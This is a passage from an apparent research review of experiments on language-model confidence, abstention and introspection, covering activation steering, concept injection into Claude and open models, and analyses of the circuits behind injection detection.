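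The researchers used the probability of the chosen number as their main measure of confidence. They first corrected it for overconfidence with the temperature formula from the previous section, using the temperature that gave the lowest calibration error on 1,000 other questions.

Phase 2 used the same questions with a fifth option added. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, though every question had one, and an instruction to choose 5 if the model didn't see "a clearly correct answer".

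| Model | Correct answers, Phase 1 | Abstentions, Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% |

The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. GPT-4o correctly answered 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer, so abstaining improved its accuracy by about five percentage points.

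To find out what the abstentions depended on, the researchers fitted a logistic model:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty))

With confidence as the only predictor, GPT-4o's β₀ was 2.75 and its β_C was −4.87. These coefficients predict that GPT-4o will abstain 58% of the time when its Phase 1 confidence is 0.5 and 16% of the time when it is 0.9.

The difficulty score was the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly, with the options in a different order each time. A larger version of the statistical model also included how closely the question matched text on Wikipedia and ten numbers summarising the question's meaning, derived from a text embedding (a list of numbers that another model computes for a whole sentence). With all the predictors included, a one-standard-deviation change in confidence had an effect of 0.99, about ten times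 that of any other predictor. Difficulty no longer had a significant effect for GPT-4o, though it still did for Gemma in a statistical model with confidence and difficulty as predictors.

The controls for surface cues were fairly coarse, since the ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in the embeddings. All the predictors together explained little of GPT-4o's behavior, with a pseudo-R² of 0.139, where 0 means the predictors don't help and 1 means they predict every decision.

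A probe on Gemma's activations gives better evidence that its confidence doesn't come only from cues in the question. At the end of the question, before the options, the activations predicted almost none of the variation in its confidence. Just before the answer, they explained 58% of the variation in its answer-based confidence and 39% of the variation in its stated confidence. Gemma's confidence therefore depended on how it processed the options, not just on how hard the question looked. But the options can also contain cues, such as a name that obviously doesn't fit.

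### Steering Gemma's confidence

For Phase 3, the researchers needed a vector that represented high confidence. They took Phase 2 questions that Gemma had answered correctly and computed a margin for each:

margin = confidence in the best answer − confidence in option 5

They averaged Gemma's activations over 25 questions with a high margin and over 25 with a low margin, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a vector. Both groups had a similar mix of chosen numbers, so the vector shouldn't simply favour option 2 over option 3. They then added the vector to Gemma's activations on 500 other questions to raise confidence, or subtracted it to lower confidence.

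Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

When steering raised the share of questions Gemma answered from a third to nearly all, its accuracy on answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If its answers to the original third stayed the same, it got about 51% of the additional questions right. Steering therefore strongly affected how readily Gemma answered, but the questions it declined when answering only a third were only slightly more likely than the others to be ones it would have got wrong.

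### Giving the model a threshold

In Phase 4, the researchers prompted models to estimate privately how likely their answer was to be correct, and to output 5 if the estimate was below a given threshold. Outputting 5 meant asking a more knowledgeable model for advice. The researchers varied the threshold from 0 to 100% in steps of ten.

Higher thresholds made all four models abstain more often. For GPT-4o, the threshold and its Phase 1 confidence had similar effects (1.03 and 1.09 in standardised units), while difficulty had an effect of only 0.05. Leaving difficulty aside, GPT-4o abstained half of the time when

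threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

A model that followed the instruction perfectly would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold equalled its confidence. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. DeepSeek came much closer, reaching that point at a threshold of about 76%.

The results also depended on the prompt's wording. With the original prompt, Gemma hardly ever abstained unless the threshold was very high, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. This choice guaranteed that the threshold would strongly affect how often Gemma abstained. Gemma also abstained more often when it was less confident, which the choice of prompt did not guarantee.

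### Monitoring or competition between options

The digit 5 has no connection with doubt in ordinary writing, but the prompt explained its meaning in English. In Phase 2, that explanation wasn't clearly about the model. A model that outputs 5 because none of the other options looks right is judging those options, as it would with "none of the above". The digit 5 was always the last option and always meant abstaining, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of its meaning from a preference for that digit or position.

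As with the pass letter in the Delegate Game, 5 could also win because no answer stood out. The steering vector makes this problem worse because the researchers built it using a margin that included option 5, so the high-confidence examples were by definition ones where 5 was unlikely. Option 5's average confidence was 0.12 in that group and 0.27 in the other. Part of the vector's effect may therefore have come from directly lowering the probability of the digit 5.

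The researchers used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among intermediate steps, to try to identify how steering worked. It attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability between option 5 and the answers, and 26% to a change in how confidence translated into abstention. They interpret the larger share as evidence that confidence drives abstention. But Gemma always output its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when option 5 was more probable than any answer. A shift of probability from option 5 to the answers is therefore nearly the same thing as abstaining less, whatever caused the shift.

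Phase 4 doesn't settle the question either. A higher threshold in the prompt might raise the probability of 5 on every question. The model would then abstain first where its answers were weakest, without comparing its confidence with anything.

The stated ratings are harder to explain by competition between the options. In a separate run, the researchers showed each model its Phase 1 answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. These ratings helped predict abstention in all four models even after accounting for answer-based confidence, although they were worse than that confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. If only competition mattered, the answer probabilities should have been enough to predict abstention. But those probabilities came from a prompt without option 5 and measured the later competition imperfectly, so the ratings may have captured some of what they missed.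 The researchers consider the results consistent with second-order processing but don't claim that the results establish it.

### Stated confidence and readiness to commit

An experiment can remove the competition by asking for the answer first and the decision later. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) did this with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and newer models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Later, it saw its own answer and chose either to commit to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or to replace it with "I don't know".

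Kumaran compared how well the ratings predicted this decision with how well they predicted whether the answer was right. Both measures were AUCs, where 0.5 is chance:

gap = AUC for the decision − AUC for correctness

The main results came from eight comparisons, with four models each tested without written reasoning on two datasets. When models rated their confidence in words such as "likely", the gap ranged from 0.05 to 0.26, with a median of 0.13. For answer probabilities, the median gap was 0.02. The ratings were therefore more informative about whether a model would stand by its answer than about whether the answer was right.

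A gap between how well the ratings predict the decision and how well they predict correctness could appear even if the ratings carried only information about correctness. If a model commits whenever its rating exceeds some level, the rating will predict the decision perfectly and correctness less well. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that answer probabilities could predict. The remaining part still predicted the decision but was close to chance at predicting correctness. The gap also appeared in four reasoning models.

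This leftover part may come from a misleading surface cue. Suppose a model gives higher ratings to answers about famous people and also commits to them more often, although it is no more accurate on those questions. The rating and the decision would then agree with each other but be unrelated to correctness.

The model's activations provide some evidence that the two responses share an internal source. In two Gemma models, the activations right after the answer, before any prompt about abstaining, predicted whether the model would later commit. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed the later decision. That direction came from the first step, when the model had no option to abstain, so it avoids one of the problems with the earlier vector. But it could still represent either a judgment about the answer or something else, such as how famous the person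 in the answer is.

These findings affect how to score a test with arbitrary responses. If K tracks a model's readiness to commit, K can be an accurate report of an internal state even when the answer is wrong. Comparing K only with correctness would miss this, so it helps to compare K with the model's later decisions too.

### Abstaining on the strength of the answer

Sensible abstention may not require any separate judgment. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, models that can process images made simple choices, for example about which of two patches had the higher contrast. The researchers measured how strongly a model favoured one answer by the difference between the scores (logits) it gave the two answers:

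LD = score of A − score of B

The sign of LD shows which answer the model favours, and its size shows by how much.

The researchers could control difficulty more directly with images than with trivia. They made many images with the same difference in contrast and varied only irrelevant details such as random noise. Among images of equal difficulty, Qwen 2.5 7B was more often right when LD was larger. Its LD therefore contained information about individual choices beyond the intended difficulty of the image.

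When the models could abstain, they withheld low-confidence answers nearly optimally, and the answers they gave were almost always correct. The same signal could determine both the answer, by its sign, and whether the model abstained, by its size. This is close to Carruthers's first-order account of the monkeys' choices.

Differences between the tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with Kumaran's finding that stated confidence adds something to answer probabilities. In the image tasks, a single quantity determines the correct answer, while a factual question can also trigger associations that affect whether a model commits to an answer. Even with images, the full pattern did not hold for complex visual reasoning, though LD still predicted correctness. The strength of an answer may therefore mainly determine whether models abstain when little else is relevant, while other factors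 may also play a role when they recall facts.

### Concepts injected into Claude

Confidence is correlated with many features of a question. An experimenter can instead insert a randomly chosen state into the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with nine versions of Claude. To get a vector for "all caps", for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one.

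At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In successful trials, they reported an injected thought before writing anything that could have revealed it. The test was designed to require internal access, since nothing in the prompt indicated whether a concept had been injected.

The models reported in ordinary English, and the prompt supplied much of the vocabulary. This would be a serious problem in most tests, but here a model that was only imitating introspective writing would claim to notice a thought equally often with and without an injection. The random injection therefore controls for imitation without arbitrary symbols. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) notes that Claude models in regular use gave no false positives in 100 control trials.

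That applies only to the detection and the name of the concept. Opus 4.1 also said the "all caps" thought stood out unnaturally, and Lindsey points out that the model may invent such details.

Answering in English can cause a different problem if the injection itself makes the model more likely to say "yes". Arbitrary symbols would help, because swapping their meanings in half of the trials would cancel out a bias towards either symbol.

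In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's side of the conversation and asked whether it was intentional. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted it as intended. The model apparently checked the word against its earlier activations as well as the text.

### A prompt that imitates an injection

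In Lindsey's detection test, "something was injected" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials, so a model could succeed by detecting any irregularity. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a condition with an unusual prompt and no injection. The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept such as olives and that everything it said had to relate to that concept. They tested open models because outsiders can't change Claude's activations.

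When the only available responses were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected some of the real injections and gave few false alarms on ordinary trials. But they often labelled the obsession prompt an injection. Gemma 3 27B labelled it an injection in 48.5% of cases and detected only 10.9% of real injections.

The researchers then added a third response for a manipulated prompt. None of the models could reliably tell the two manipulations apart. With one wording of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B responded as follows:

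| What happened | Reported nothing | Reported an injection | Reported a manipulated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama attributed the real injections almost equally to each of the two kinds of manipulation. The results aren't entirely negative, because Llama reported an injection more than twice as often after a real one as after the obsession prompt. But results varied a lot between concepts, and Llama performed near chance with the other wording.

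In the bottom row, anyone who reads "You are obsessed with olives" can tell that someone has manipulated the prompt, yet Llama reported this only 27.7% of the time. Those trials required no introspection, so Llama may not have understood the task or the labels. Its failure on the test is therefore weaker evidence that it lacked access to its activations.

The injection layer may also matter. For each model, the researchers used the layer at which it detected injections best. In the main results, this was layer 2 for Llama 3.1 70B, the earliest layer they tried, while Opus 4 and 4.1 were most sensitive about two-thirds of the way through the network. A concept added at layer 2 passes through almost the whole network, much as a concept in the prompt does, so the two may be harder to tell apart.

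None of this rescues the two-response test as evidence of introspection, because a general sensitivity to irregularity would produce the same reports.

### The second-order condition

Singh and colleagues argue that even a perfect score with three responses wouldn't be enough to show metacognition. They require a second-order representation, which is one about another of the model's states, such as "my answer was a guess". Their counterexample is a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could detect injections reliably and has privileged access, but it represents nothing about its own processing.

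The difficulty is in applying the condition. The researchers admit that they have no direct test for it, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They instead suggest three kinds of evidence:

- The signal responds to different kinds of abnormality, if that is what it is supposed to represent.
- Other processes use it as information about the model, for example to hedge or abstain.
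- It can be separated from the cue that normally triggers it.

The abstention experiments provide some evidence of the second kind, but not of the third. For confidence, the cue would be a near-tie between answers. An experimenter could separate confidence from this cue by offering two correct options, such as "Holland" and "the Netherlands". A model able to answer correctly might split its probability between them, even though either is correct. If it abstained more often, the likely reason would be competition between the options. If it answered as readily as usual, its decision would have to depend on something other than the near-tie.

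*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) rejects the contrast between introspection and anomaly detection. It counts detecting an internal change as introspective access if the report depends on the change, the influence is internal, and the report isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer. These criteria come from Lindsey, who also requires a representation of the state itself. Lindsey's example of direct translation is a model that says "I am thinking about love" only because an injection made "love" the most likely next word. Lindsey acknowledges that the Claude experiments give only indirect evidence of anything more than direct translation.

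By this looser standard, the rule about the size of the activations might qualify as introspection. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "introspection" means, which no experiment will settle. Whether models have anything more elaborate is an empirical question.

### How models detect an injection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the mechanism in open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts and first tested whether some of the vectors merely made the model more likely to answer "yes".

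Detection depended on more than a single direction in the concept vector. Swapping the component along that direction between detected and undetected concepts lowered the detection rate for detected concepts from 66.1% to 39.0%, and swapping the rest of the vector instead lowered it to 44.4%. If the single direction were solely responsible, the first swap should have reversed the results. The researchers also injected the difference between two concepts, both as A minus B and as B minus A. Both injections triggered detection for 23.3% of the pairs of detected concepts, whereas a single direction could explain detection in at most one of the two.

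The researchers traced detection to two groups of features, which are directions in the activations that respond to particular patterns. Soon after the injection, one group responds to disturbances in many directions and suppresses the second group, which normally promotes the answer "no". Naming the concept depends on largely different mechanisms in later layers.

This is more elaborate than a rule about size. It partly meets Singh and colleagues' first suggestion, because different disturbances feed into the same response, but all of those disturbances were injected vectors. The circuit could still be a sophisticated anomaly detector, since it might also respond to an odd prompt, and the evidence doesn't show that the model uses the signal for anything except answering the question.

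The ability also depended on training. Gemma's base version reported detecting something in about 40% of trials, with or without an injection. In another model, OLMo, the ability to distinguish trials with an injection from those without first appeared in the version trained with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Training OLMo only to imitate the preferred answers didn't produce this ability.

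Later training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's tendency to deny that it has thoughts may therefore cause many false negatives, and having it answer with a neutral symbol might avoid some of them.

Explicit training can produce much better detection, but not necessarily by the same mechanism. Singh and colleagues report that a Qwen model trained for the task in *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) detected 95.5% of injections without false positives. Rivera and Africa found no small group of components that detection depended on. Instead, the network gradually turned different injected vectors towards a shared direction.

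Ferrara found no such ability in eight untrained open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Across 11,216 pairs of trials, the models' reports separated real interventions from sham ones with an AUC of 0.5007. But in the two models with calibrated intervention strengths, a probe detected the interventions from the activations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. These results don't directly contradict those of Macar and colleagues, because the models were smaller than Gemma 3 27B and the interventions were different.

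In one of the eight models, Qwen2.5 7B, the yes-or-no answer never changed, but the model's confidence in that answer was lower after a real intervention. Confidence distinguished trials with a real intervention from those without one with an AUC of 0.647. An experimenter who recorded only "yes" or "no" would have concluded that the intervention had no effect on the model's report.
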